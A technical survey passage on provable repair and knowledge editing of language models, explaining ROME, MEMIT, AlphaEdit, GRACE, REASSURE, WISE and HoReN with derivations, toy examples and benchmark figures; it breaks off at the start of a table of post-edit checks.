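Only nine of the 42 GPT-2 prompts reported in the main text needed repair, because the others were already below the toxicity threshold. The solver ran 17 times on those nine, and FORGE committed 16 of the edits and rolled back one. All nine repairs ended with no part of the text above 0.1. The margin certificates for GPT-2's repairs therefore cover at most 16 positions in nine continuations.

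The appendix gives a different count, with 36 to 40 samples "actually participating in repair" for each model. FORGE skips prompts with a toxicity below 0.05, so the larger number may include prompts between 0.05 and the repair threshold of 0.1, which would pass through the procedure without an edit. Hsu and colleagues don't say whether it does, and they give commit statistics only for GPT-2.

The smaller count also affects their claim that FORGE is unusually stable with little data. They varied the number of GPT-2 prompts from one to 42 and found that the QP's bias fell in steps and never rose, while LoRA's jumped up and down. But if 33 of the 42 prompts need no repair, adding one of them doesn't change the QP's weights, whereas adding any prompt can change LoRA's training run.

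### Other guarantees for models that write text

Hsu and colleagues describe FORGE as the first provable repair of generative language models. *CertiPatch* (Uyar, 2026) takes a simpler approach, limiting answers to "Yes" or "No" and testing every prompt in a finite family. It leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small trained correction to the model's internal vectors for prompts in that family. It trains the correction on a sample of these prompts, searches the whole family for failures, adds the worst ones to the training set and repeats.

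On Pythia-410M, a small language model, the correction left no failures among 10,000 comparisons of numbers, 10,000 parity questions and 32,767 strings of brackets. In a larger family of prompts, it failed on 11,026 of the 80,000 tested. Uyar calls the result an empirical guarantee, not formal verification, but for the three families tested in full it is a point guarantee on every prompt. The model also answered all 10,000 parity questions correctly when fine-tuned with LoRA, so the guarantee came from testing every prompt, not from the method of correction.

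As a side effect, the parity correction changed 12.5% of the longer texts the model wrote with it switched on, and the other two corrections changed all of them. Corrections could also interfere with each other. Adding together the separately trained comparison and parity corrections produced 5,003 parity failures, while training them in sequence or jointly produced none. All of these results come from one random seed. In tests on GPT-2, six altered versions of the method gave identical figures for side effects and correction size, so some of the alterations may not have taken effect.

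Some guarantees show only that existing predictions won't change. *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (Eamaz and Soltanalian, 2026) identifies output-layer weights that can change together without altering a model's predictions on a stated set of texts. Suppose the winning token's logit leads a competitor's by 2, and the permitted changes can move the winner's logit by at most 0.7 and the competitor's by at most 0.9. The lead can shrink by at most 1.6, so the competitor can't overtake the winner. The proof checks this for every competitor in the vocabulary, which FORGE's preservation certificate doesn't do. It explicitly holds the feature vectors fixed.

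In a version of GPT-2 whose output layer has binary weights, one study found 50,623 weights whose signs could flip in any combination without changing a prediction on 23,735 listed contexts. A repair confined to these weights would need no preservation constraints for those contexts. For new text, the study gives a statistical bound. It tested a set of 27,550 output weights in OLMoE, a model with about 7 billion weights, on 8,192 new passages and obtained an upper bound of 0.217% on the chance that any permitted edit would change a prediction. But the weights qualify because changing them has so little effect, so they may be too weak to correct an error.

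Other researchers repair failures that extend over a whole answer and measure the outcome. *Tree-Ising* (2026) uses a solver to choose which weights to multiply by a power of two, so that small reasoning models stop getting stuck in loops. One version scored 55.1% on the MATH-500 mathematics problems. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) compares a 27-billion-weight model before and after it edits itself, using the same random seed. On some problems, the original model reached the right result but then repeated one sentence until it hit the 16,384-token limit, while the edited model stopped and answered. Ruling out such loops with margin constraints would require knowing in advance at which token each answer should end.

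## Editing facts by rewriting a feed-forward layer

FORGE borrowed its null-space editor from the locate-then-edit methods. To change a fact, these methods pick a layer that seems to hold it, then compute a new weight matrix for that layer, usually from a formula that solves a least-squares problem, sometimes with an exact constraint. The mathematics is close to that of provable repair, but a repair constrains the model's final output, while these edits constrain only the output of a middle layer.

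### The feed-forward layer as a memory

The second matrix of a feed-forward layer, **U**, multiplies the vector **k** that the nonlinear function outputs. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) treats the layer as a memory with one entry for each hidden unit. Each unit has a key, which detects some pattern in the input, and a value, which is a column of **U**. The unit's activation, which is its entry in **k**, sets how much of that column the layer adds to its output. If **k** is (2, 0, 1), the output is twice the first column plus the third.

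*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME, which uses a coarser version of this idea. The whole vector **k** is the key, and the output **Uk** is the value. When a model reads "Halden Foods", the key at "Foods" represents the company, and the value carries facts about it.

*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls knowledge retrieval "one interpretation" of the layer. The algebra of an edit doesn't depend on that interpretation, because for any nonzero key and any chosen value, some change to **U** will map the key to the value.

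### Causal tracing

To choose a layer, Meng and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle". They first recorded every internal vector in a normal run. They then added random noise to the subject's token vectors, which usually made the model lose the answer, and repeated this noisy run with one recorded vector put back. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the answer depends on information in that vector.

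Across 1,000 facts, the noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring one vector at the last token of the subject, in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 percentage points on average. Restoring outputs at that token over ten neighbouring layers at a time recovered up to 6.6 points for feed-forward outputs, but only 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model retrieve facts when the model processes the end of a name, and that attention later copies those facts to the end of the prompt. Some facts don't fit this pattern, such as the manufacturer of "Windows Media Player", which the model retrieves at "Windows" rather than at "Player".

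### ROME's rank-one update

Let **k**<sub>e</sub> be the key for the subject of the edit and **v**<sub>e</sub> the value that should replace the old one. The layer's output has to change by **t** = **v**<sub>e</sub> − **Uk**<sub>e</sub>. Let the columns of **K** be keys sampled from ordinary text, whose outputs should change as little as possible. ROME solves

minimize ‖**ΔK**‖² subject to **Δk**<sub>e</sub> = **t**

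where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Meng and colleagues write the objective as the error in recalling a set of stored values, and assume that training left **U** with the smallest possible error. Under that assumption the two versions have the same solution. The version above doesn't need the assumption, so the update is the least disruptive one for the sampled keys even if **U** never was an optimal memory.

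Write **C** for **KK**<sup>T</sup>, which records how strongly the sampled keys use each direction. Adding a vector of Lagrange multipliers **Λ** for the constraint and setting the derivative to zero gives

**ΔC** = **Λk**<sub>e</sub><sup>T</sup>, so **Δ** = **Λ**(**C**<sup>−1</sup>**k**<sub>e</sub>)<sup>T</sup>

Substituting this into the constraint gives **Λ** = **t** / (**k**<sub>e</sub><sup>T</sup>**C**<sup>−1</sup>**k**<sub>e</sub>). The change is a column vector times a row vector, which is why the method's full name is Rank-One Model Editing.

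For example, let **U** be the 2 × 2 identity matrix, so that every value equals its key. Let **C** be the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 4, so that ordinary keys use the second direction more. The edit key is (1, 1) and its new value should be (2, 1), so **t** is (1, 0).

- **C**<sup>−1</sup>**k**<sub>e</sub> = (1, 0.25)
- **k**<sub>e</sub><sup>T</sup>**C**<sup>−1</sup>**k**<sub>e</sub> = 1 + 0.25 = 1.25
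- **Λ** = (1, 0) / 1.25 = (0.8, 0)

The change to the first row is 0.8 × (1, 0.25) = (0.8, 0.2), and the second row stays the same. The new first row is (1.8, 0.2), which sends (1, 1) to 2 as required. For this change, ‖**ΔK**‖² is 0.8² × 1 + 0.2² × 4 = 0.8. The smallest change to the weights, which ignores **C**, would instead add (0.5, 0.5) to the first row and make ‖**ΔK**‖² equal to 1.25.

Every other key **k** shifts too, by

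**t** × (**k**<sub>e</sub><sup>T</sup>**C**<sup>−1</sup>**k**) / (**k**<sub>e</sub><sup>T</sup>**C**<sup>−1</sup>**k**<sub>e</sub>)

The fraction is the key's weighted overlap with the edited key. It is 0.8 for the key (1, 0), 0.2 for (0, 1), and zero for (1, −4), so the last key keeps its old value.

### Where the exactness stops

The equality **Δk**<sub>e</sub> = **t** holds exactly, up to rounding, only for the stored key. ROME computes that key as an average over 50 short random texts, each followed by the subject's name. A real prompt's key is usually close to this average but not equal to it, so even the edit prompt may not produce the exact target value.

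ROME also searches for the target value. It substitutes a trial vector for the layer's output at the end of the subject and adjusts that vector by gradient descent until the model gives the new answer a high probability. A penalty discourages changes to how the model continues "Halden Foods is a". The search may not find a vector that works. Even after ROME writes the vector into **U**, no constraint covers what the later layers do with it, so the model must be run again to confirm that it gives the new answer.

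A paraphrase can produce a different key. In the toy example, a paraphrase with the key (1, 0.8) would receive 96% of the shift, and one with the key (0.5, 1) would receive 60%. The formula gives these shares exactly, but it does not determine how much of the shift the later layers need to produce the new answer.

Editing one fact about a subject can also change other facts about it. Each token's representation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so "Halden Foods is run by" and "Halden Foods was founded by" give identical keys at "Foods". Any change to **U** therefore changes the layer's output there by the same amount for both prompts. Whether the edit changes the chief executive but not the founder depends entirely on how later layers use the new value.

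### ROME's results on CounterFact

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact to test ROME. They edited GPT-2 XL with 7,500 of the benchmark's false statements, one at a time. The constrained fine-tuning in the table limits how far any weight can move.

| Method | Edit prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
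| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME was the only method to do well in all three columns. However, an edit passes this test if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, even if a third answer is more probable than both. FORGE's margin certificates have the same limitation. Chen and colleagues use a stricter score, on which the unedited GPT-2 XL gets 0.00 rather than 22.2. ROME scores 99.35 on the edit prompts by this measure, but only 46.71 on paraphrases.

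Fifteen volunteers also compared generated text after 50 edits. They were 1.8 times more likely to choose ROME's text over text from constrained fine-tuning as more consistent with the new fact, though they found it somewhat less fluent. The generated text can include claims that weren't part of the edit. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he had invented the first vaccine. Edits also don't work in reverse, so a model edited to say that Halden Foods is run by Reyes needs a second edit to answer which company Reyes runs.

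### Whether tracing finds the right layer

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether causal tracing predicts where an edit will succeed. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J had learned and edited each one at several layers with ROME. Many facts seemed to be stored outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and its successor usually edit, but editing within that range still worked.

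Each edit's score was the rise in the probability of the new answer, as a fraction of the largest possible rise. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between this score and the tracing effect was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, which may have left little for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues therefore repeated the test with other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average in these tests, which left more room for tracing to help, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. They got similar results with GPT-2 XL, the zsRE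 dataset and another way of locating facts. All their prompts were short English statements of fact, and no model had more than six billion weights.

The ROME paper had already offered a partial reply, conjecturing that any middle feed-forward layer could store any fact equally well. If so, an edit should work even in layers where tracing finds nothing. Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so. They find this puzzling because arbitrarily swapping a transformer's layers greatly damages the model. The ROME paper, however, cites evidence that exchanging layers changes little.

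ROME's procedure probably explains part of the result. The equality constraint has a solution at any layer, and the search for **v**<sub>e</sub> tests each trial vector against the model's final answer. An edit at one layer should therefore succeed if later layers can use a vector inserted there, wherever the old fact came from. Hase and colleagues still credit tracing with showing that the subject's last token matters, since ROME works better there on average than at other tokens.

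### MEMIT: many facts over several layers

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended ROME to thousands of facts at once. Their method, MEMIT, replaces the equality with another squared error:

minimize ‖**ΔK**‖² + ‖**ΔK**<sub>1</sub> − **T**‖²

The columns of **K**<sub>1</sub> are the keys of the new facts, and the columns of **T** are the changes their values need. Setting the derivative to zero gives

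**Δ** = **TK**<sub>1</sub><sup>T</sup>(**C** + **K**<sub>1</sub>**K**<sub>1</sub><sup>T</sup>)<sup>−1</sup>

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME and MEMIT as two versions of the same objective and argues that MEMIT's relaxed constraint makes a closed formula for batches possible. Equality constraints also have a batch formula, **Δ** = **T**(**K**<sub>1</sub><sup>T</sup>**C**<sup>−1</sup>**K**<sub>1</sub>)<sup>−1</sup>**K**<sub>1</sub><sup>T</sup>**C**<sup>−1</sup>, provided no key is a weighted sum of the others. But if two nearly parallel keys had different targets, meeting both exactly would require a very large change to the weights. MEMIT avoids this by allowing the layer's outputs to differ from their targets.

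In the toy example, MEMIT's formula sends (1, 1) to (1.56, 1) instead of (2, 1). A multiplier on **C**, typically 15,000 times the average for one sampled key, sets the balance between old and new facts. GPT-J's keys have 16,384 components, and at that setting the layer would make only about half the needed change for a single key typical of the sampled text. Keys for subjects' names may not be typical, so the actual fraction could be quite different.

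MEMIT spreads each edit over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). It uses gradient descent to find the vector that layer 8 should output at the last token of each subject. The update to layer 3 is meant to produce a sixth of the required change, the update to layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on up to layer 8, whose update is meant to produce all the rest. Updating a layer changes the keys in the layers above it, so MEMIT recomputes the keys after each update.

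Meng and colleagues inserted 10,000 zsRE facts into GPT-J. Here an answer counts only if the model ranks it first.

| Method | Edit prompt | Paraphrases | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 26.4% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 69.6% | 64.8% | 24.1% |
| ROME, one fact after another | 21.0% | 19.6% | 0.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 89.7% | 26.6% |

ROME's exact constraint covers only the key being edited, so it does not protect the keys of earlier edits. After 10,000 edits, most had failed, and the model had also lost nearly all the unrelated facts.

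### AlphaEdit: protecting the old keys exactly

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) instead puts the exact constraint on the preserved keys. It requires **ΔK**<sub>0</sub> = 0, where the columns of **K**<sub>0</sub> come from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia. Liu and colleagues later used the same rule in X-Edit to keep a layer's output the same for its anchor vectors.

To enforce it, AlphaEdit finds the eigenvectors of **K**<sub>0</sub>**K**<sub>0</sub><sup>T</sup>. Each eigenvalue measures how much the preserved keys use that direction, and a value of zero means that none of them does. The matrix **P** projects onto the unused directions, and AlphaEdit solves

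minimize ‖**ΔPK**<sub>1</sub> − **T**‖² + ‖**ΔP**‖² + ‖**ΔPK**<sub>p</sub>‖²

The first term fits the new facts, the second keeps the update small, and the third protects the keys of earlier edits, **K**<sub>p</sub>. The weight change is **ΔP**.

However, there may be no unused directions. In the toy example the eigenvalues are 1 and 4, so an exact **P** would be zero and would block every edit. ROME's derivation assumes that **C** has an inverse, which means that ordinary keys use every direction. If the preserved keys do too, AlphaEdit's exact constraint allows no edit. X-Edit's 500 anchors can use at most 500 of the 16,384 directions, but 100,000 keys could easily use them all.

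Fang and colleagues deal with this in a footnote, which says that eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero in practice and that their experiments treat any value up to 0.01 as zero. The equality then becomes an inequality. Since every remaining direction has an eigenvalue of at most 0.01,

‖**ΔPK**<sub>0</sub>‖² ≤ 0.01 × ‖**ΔP**‖²

This is still a guarantee, but it depends on the size of the update as well as the projection. (If the code divides **K**<sub>0</sub>**K**<sub>0</sub><sup>T</sup> by the number of keys first, the left side becomes an average over keys.)

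In the toy example, the first direction would count as unused with a threshold of 2. The table compares the three formulas, with one edit and a multiplier of 1 for MEMIT.

| Method | New key | Preserved keys | Output for (1, 1) | Shift for (1, 0) | Shift for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Exact | Least squares | (2, 1) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| MEMIT | Least squares | Least squares | (1.56, 1) | 0.44 | 0.11 |
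| AlphaEdit | Least squares | Exact in directions above the threshold | (1.5, 1) | 0.5 | 0 |

AlphaEdit's main experiment made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in sequence. On CounterFact, AlphaEdit scored 98.90 on edit prompts (compared with 65.65 for MEMIT), 94.22 on paraphrases (64.65) and 67.88 on neighbouring subjects (51.56). MEMIT did much better on GPT-J, scoring 98.55 on edit prompts and 95.50 on paraphrases.

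Fang and colleagues say they "theoretically prove" that an edited model's output stays unchanged for preserved knowledge. Yet Llama's score on neighbouring subjects fell by more than 21 points after the edits, from 89.48. Both can be true because the neighbours' keys may not be among the preserved ones, and even if they were, the threshold would allow some change.

With an exact projection, the claim about the whole model's output could hold for a listed prompt if the preserved keys included the key at every position in the prompt, for every edited layer. The first edited layer would then give the same outputs as before, so each later edited layer would receive the same keys and the final logits would not change. A 20-token prompt can use up 20 of the 16,384 directions in each layer, so about 800 unrelated prompts could use them all.

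*When Successful Knowledge Graph Edits Displace Correct Answers* (2026) shows this limit in practice for knowledge graphs, where vectors represent facts in a database. It proves that each independent score that must be preserved removes one direction available to the edit. Using vectors of length 256, it examined 16 relations, each with at least 1,000 facts to protect, and found that no direction remained for 15 of them.

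### Later work on preservation

*EvoEdit* (2025) updates the projection as edits accumulate to protect earlier edits as well as the original keys, but it still only approximates the unused directions. *BetaEdit* (2026) measured how far the layer's outputs for preserved keys drift from their old values on Llama 3 8B. AlphaEdit's drift was nonzero, grew with the number of edits, and was often larger than MEMIT's. *BetaEdit* attributes this to the approximate null space.

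The formulas suggest why MEMIT can drift less. MEMIT penalizes each direction in proportion to how much old keys use it, while AlphaEdit penalizes all directions below its threshold equally, whether the eigenvalue is 0 or 0.009. The bound above also loosens as the total weight change grows.

In *FisherEdit*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) examined AlphaEdit's projection for Llama 3 8B. Only a few dozen directions were above the default threshold, so **P** was almost the identity matrix. Switching off the projection barely changed the scores over most of the range of settings they tried. Changing the weight on the size penalty, ‖**ΔP**‖², made a large difference, and with a very small weight the edits failed. Lowering the threshold protected neighbouring facts better but sharply reduced success on edit prompts and paraphrases, presumably because the new facts needed some of the removed directions.

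Yang and colleagues' own method drops the projection and penalizes the change to each weight separately. The penalty is larger for weights that strongly affect the model's loss on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They justify the penalty as an approximation of how much an edit changes the model's output probabilities. The approximation holds for small edits and ignores interactions between weights, so it doesn't bound the damage from a particular edit. On CounterFact, the method's average score was 1.1 to 2.4 points higher than AlphaEdit's on three models.

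*Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (2025) tries to keep a layer's weight vectors evenly spread in direction, which it measures by hyperspherical energy. Its theorem gives an upper limit on the change in energy in terms of the change in the layer's outputs. This doesn't imply that stable energy keeps the outputs stable. Rotating all the weight vectors together would leave the energy the same but change almost every output.

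### Constraining the answer as well as the layer

The margin constraints of provable repair could replace ROME's equality constraint. In the last feed-forward layer of a model with no bias after it, the wanted token beats a competitor exactly when **d** · (**z** + **Δk**) > 0, where **z** is the vector that reached the final normalization before the edit. A QP could minimize ‖**ΔK**‖² subject to one such inequality for each competing token, with a small positive number in place of zero. For one prompt, the solution has the same form as ROME's, a column times (**C**<sup>−1</sup>**k**)<sup>T</sup>, but solving the QP gives the column without gradient descent. A solution would prove that the model's next token is the right one.

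The key is less useful when the edit is in the last feed-forward layer. No attention follows that layer, so the edit has to act at the end of the prompt, where the key depends on the whole question. When Meng and colleagues moved ROME's edit to tokens after the subject, generalization or specificity became poor. Each paraphrase would need its own set of about 50,000 inequalities for GPT-J's vocabulary, and a name with several tokens would need a separate set for each token.

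Repairing a middle layer would require WARP's repeated tangent approximations. The guarantee would come from the final rerun, as it does for an ordinary ROME edit. The solver's advantage would be handling many prompts together.

A guarantee that covers unlisted paraphrases would require proving that every key in some region leads to the right answer. For an edit at layer 8 of GPT-J, the proof would have to carry sound bounds through about 20 more layers, which together have more than 300,000 hidden units at every token position.

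## Editing with an outside memory or added neurons

A ROME or MEMIT update changes a matrix that every prompt passes through, so it can alter the output for any prompt. Other editors leave the original weights unchanged, store each correction separately, and check whether it applies to each input. If no correction applies, the output is the same as the original model's.

SERAC, from Mitchell and colleagues, uses a scope classifier to determine whether a stored edit applies to a question. If one does, a second, smaller model reads the edit and the question and answers in place of the original model. The classifier and the smaller model are trained separately, the latter only on in-scope inputs.

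Because both parts read text, SERAC can in principle answer questions that follow from an edit, such as which company Tomas Reyes runs. How well it does this depends on its training examples. In tests by Chen and colleagues, it scored at most 20% on MQuAKE's multi-step questions, and 46% to 49% after they added a little training data. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) applies a similar idea to questions about images. Its method first retrieves a stored edit, then checks whether the edit covers the question.

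### Keys, radii and splits in GRACE

Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, use a distance instead of a classifier. Their method, GRACE, wraps one layer of the model and keeps a list of entries, each with three parts:

- a key, which is the vector that entered the layer when the model read the edit prompt
- a value, which is a vector to use in place of the layer's normal output
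- a radius around the key

For each new input, GRACE finds the nearest key. If the input's vector is within that key's radius, the stored value replaces the layer's output. Otherwise the layer runs as usual. In a text generator, the value replaces the output only at the last token of the prompt. GRACE finds each value with 100 steps of gradient descent toward the desired answer.

When a new edit arrives, GRACE compares the edit's distance from the nearest key with the sum of that key's radius and the initial radius given to new entries.

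- If the distance is larger, GRACE adds a new entry.
- If it is smaller and the two edits have the same answer, GRACE adds the initial radius to the existing key's radius and stores no new entry.
- If it is smaller and the answers differ, GRACE adds an entry and sets both radii to half the distance between the keys.

Suppose keys have only two components, and GRACE has stored two edits. The first has the key (0, 0) for the question "Who is the chief executive of Halden Foods?" and a value for the answer "Tomas Reyes". The second has the key (8, 0) for "Where is Brandt Dairy based?" and a value for the answer "Graz". The paraphrase "Who runs Halden Foods these days?" has the vector (1.5, 2), which is 2.5 from the first key. "Who founded Halden Foods?", whose answer should not change, has the vector (1.2, 0.9), which is only 1.5 from that key. Assume the model answers "Tomas Reyes" whenever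 it uses the first value.

| Radius | Paraphrase | Founder question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Anna Berg" (wrong) | Unchanged (right) |
| 2 | "Anna Berg" (wrong) | "Tomas Reyes" (wrong) |
| 3 | "Tomas Reyes" (right) | "Tomas Reyes" (wrong) |

No radius can include the paraphrase and exclude the founder question, because the founder question is closer to the key. Hartvigsen and colleagues found the same trade-off when they made 3,000 edits to a small question-answering model. Larger initial radii helped with unseen rephrasings and required fewer keys, but interfered more with other questions.

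Further edits can correct the errors, but their order matters. Suppose the initial radius is 2 and someone submits the paraphrase as an edit. It has the same answer as the Halden key, so GRACE expands that key's radius to 4, and the paraphrase now works. Next, someone submits the founder question with its correct answer. This answer differs from the Halden key's, so GRACE splits, and both radii become 0.75. The founder question now works, but the paraphrase is 2.5 from one key and 1.14 from the other, so the model again answers "Anna Berg". If the founder question had come first, the paraphrase would have received its own entry and all three answers would be right. After a split, a repairer therefore needs to rerun the earlier edits that the shrunken key covered.

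### Exact locality outside the radii

If an input's vector lies outside every radius, the wrapped layer and all later layers give their original outputs, so the logits are exactly those of the original model. This guarantee requires no bounds on softmax or GELU. It holds for a generated answer as long as no entry matches at any step where GRACE runs the lookup. SERAC gives the same guarantee for any input its classifier rejects.

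The guarantee also makes a preservation set easy to check. The layers below the wrapped one never change, so a repairer can store the vectors they produce for a million prompts once. After each edit, the repairer checks which vectors fall within a new or enlarged radius and reruns only those prompts, because only their outputs could have changed.

However, the guarantee is defined over vectors, whereas the intended scope of an edit depends on meaning. As with regions around sentence embeddings, one can tell whether a question falls inside the radius only by running the lower layers on it. If a paraphrase of the edited question falls outside the radius, the model is guaranteed to keep giving the old, wrong answer.

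### REASSURE's corrections on a polytope

REASSURE (Fu and Li) also applies a correction only in a limited region, but it has proven guarantees for the network's behavior both inside and outside that region. It finds the polytope around a faulty input on which the ReLU network is linear, then uses an LP to find a linear correction *p*(*x*) that makes every output in the polytope acceptable with the smallest maximum change.

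A second function, *g*(*x*), limits the correction to the polytope. It equals 1 inside and falls to 0 a short distance outside. The patch network computes

ReLU(*p*(*x*) + *Kg*(*x*) − *K*) − ReLU(−*p*(*x*) + *Kg*(*x*) − *K*)

where *K* is at least as large as the correction can get on any allowed input. Inside the polytope, *g* is 1 and the expression reduces to *p*(*x*). Where *g* is 0, both terms are zero.

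For example, suppose a network's output equals its input *x* between 1 and 2, but the output must not exceed 1.5. A constant correction of −0.5 is enough, with *K* = 0.5. If *g* falls to zero over a distance of 0.1, the patch adds −0.5 from 1 to 2, −0.25 at 0.95, and nothing below 0.9 or above 2.1.

Fu and Li prove that every input in the polytope meets the requirement after the repair. If *g* falls steeply enough, linear pieces that don't touch the polytope keep exactly the same output, and neighbouring pieces that met the requirement still meet it. A later patch therefore can't break an earlier one, whereas a split in GRACE can break an earlier edit. On a small aircraft network with about 3,000 weights, each patch added 66 numbers on average.

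A repaired network's output can satisfy the constraints and still be poor. *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (2023) reports that REASSURE satisfied the constraints in the regions it repaired but made the controller perform much worse there.

#### From a polytope to a ball

Replacing the polytope with a ball in a transformer's hidden layer weakens both parts of the proof. The whole network is linear inside the polytope, so a linear program can cover every point there. The layers above GRACE's ball are not linear, and one successful run on the edit prompt doesn't prove that the model will answer the other prompts in the ball correctly.

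A single run would prove the answer for every prompt in the ball if the value replaced the layer's entire output at every position and the layer had no residual connection around it. The later layers would then receive the same vectors for all of these prompts. GRACE copies the value to every token when it edits a classifier. In a text generator, however, the later layers still receive the original vectors at the positions where the value is not copied, and these vectors differ from prompt to prompt.

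Outside the region, REASSURE's guarantee applies to actual inputs, such as images, whereas GRACE's applies to hidden vectors. For AlexNet, an image classifier with about 60 million weights, a patch that started from the pixels would have been enormous, so Fu and Li started it at the third-to-last hidden layer, where it added about 500,000 numbers. The repair remained sound, but as with GRACE, they could guarantee locality only for hidden vectors, in this case those at that layer.

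GRACE's boundary is also more arbitrary, because someone has to choose its initial radius, whereas the network determines the edges of REASSURE's polytope. GRACE's correction switches off abruptly at the boundary instead of fading out continuously as REASSURE's does, so two nearly identical vectors can lead to different answers.

### Added neurons and side memories

*Transformer-Patcher* (2023) adds one hidden unit to the last feed-forward layer for each mistake and trains it to respond only to that mistake. In generated text, every wrong token counts as a separate mistake, so a name with three wrong tokens needs three units.

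A ReLU unit outputs exactly zero for every vector on one side of a plane, which gives exact locality there. But the other side is an unbounded half of the space, much larger than a ball. A GELU unit's output is almost never exactly zero, so it slightly affects the model's computation on nearly every prompt.

Each new unit adds a column to the layer's second matrix, **U**. Transformer-Patcher finds this column by ordinary training. In a model with no bias after that layer, an LP could instead choose the column and guarantee the next token, as it could for the rest of **U**.

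*WISE* (2024) makes one copy of a feed-forward layer's second matrix and writes all the edits into the copy, **U**′. At run time it calculates

‖(**U**′ − **U**)**k**‖

which is the distance between the outputs that the two matrices give for the vector **k**. If this exceeds a threshold, the model uses the copy. Otherwise it uses the original, and the output is exactly the same as before. Training pushes the score up on edit prompts and down on unrelated text.

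The side memory stays the same size however many edits it holds, but the edits share its weights. WISE reduces interference by training groups of edits on different random subsets of the weights and then merging the results. In tests reported by *HoReN*, WISE's reliability on a Qwen 2.5 model still fell from 0.90 after 100 edits to 0.21 after 10,000. An edited answer can also appear in response to unrelated prompts. Wang and colleagues show a case from earlier editors in which a model edited to give 2006 as the year an athletics competition began also answered "2006" when asked when season 5 of a series would come out.

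### HoReN: matching by direction

Among editors of this kind, HoReN reports the strongest results over long sequences of edits. It keeps GRACE's list of entries but scales every key and every input vector to length 1, so only direction matters. An input matches a key if the cosine of the angle between them exceeds a threshold (0.80 to 0.85 for Llama 3 models). Before the comparison, HoReN moves the input vector a tenth of the way toward an average of the stored keys that gives the closest keys the most weight.

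*HoReN* reports that after 1,000 edits to Llama 3.1 8B, generalization was 0.07 with ordinary distance, 0.33 with cosines, and 0.93 with cosines and the extra step. After 50,000 edits, reliability, generalization and locality were all above 0.89.

The extra step works partly like a lower threshold. If one key dominates the average, the step raises an input's cosine with that key from 0.76 to 0.80. The comparison kept the threshold fixed, so simply lowering it might have produced some of the same gain.

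HoReN also leaves the model's output exactly unchanged for any input that matches no edit. Yet its locality was only 0.63 to 0.68 on WikiBigEdit, a benchmark whose unrelated questions share subjects with the edits. The loss must therefore come from unrelated questions that matched an edit.

### Cost, conflicts and removal

A small question-answering model with about 4,500 GRACE entries took 1.32 times as long to run as the unedited model. The delay didn't grow as Hartvigsen and colleagues added entries, because the hardware can compare an input with all the keys at once as long as they fit in its memory.

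Storage depends on how many edits can share an entry. GRACE needed only 137 entries for 1,000 question-answering edits, but 1,341 for 1,392 edits that each inserted a different sentence. HoReN's memory grows by about 4 million numbers per 1,000 edits and becomes larger than WISE's fixed side memory at 14,000 to 15,000 edits. *LadderEdit* (2026) stores a compact version of every edit and uses more memory only for those that need it. It reports 5.2 times less storage than keeping every edit in full, and it remained effective at 50,000 edits.

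These methods handle successive changes to one fact badly. Suppose Reyes also leaves Halden Foods, and the owner submits the original edit prompt with a third name. The new key is at distance zero from the old one, so GRACE's published rule sets both radii to zero. Neither entry can then match, and the model answers "Anna Berg" again. HoReN would keep two entries with identical keys and different answers. The owner can avoid both problems by deleting the old entry first.

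GRACE also can't update other answers that should change as a result of an edit. In an example from Hartvigsen and colleagues, changing the model's answer about the latest pandemic in the United States from swine flu to COVID doesn't change its answer about the second-to-last one.

An edit stored as a separate entry is easier to remove than one made by changing the model's weights, because deleting the entry restores the original model's behaviour for every input that only that entry covered. Luo, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA*, give each edit its own small LoRA module and key. When they deleted four keys, the model gave its original wrong answers again, while a fifth edit whose key they kept still worked. They describe this as the first reversible editor, but Hartvigsen and colleagues had already noted that users could undo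 GRACE's edits.

Shared entries make removal less precise. Deleting a GRACE key also removes any edits it absorbed when its radius grew, and it doesn't restore neighbouring radii that shrank in a split. WISE merges its edits into one matrix, so there is no separate entry to delete. Someone who saved a ROME update could subtract it from the weights, but ROME calculated any later edits to that layer with the update in place, so removing it could change their outputs too.

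## Checking a repair or an edit after it is made

Adding or removing one edit can change the outputs of others, so maintainers of a repaired or edited model need to check it after every change. The same five checks work for both provable repair and model editing because they require only the finished model and some test inputs.

| Check | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
| Rerun the repair and preservation sets on the deployed system | Rounding, quantization or batching that removes a margin |
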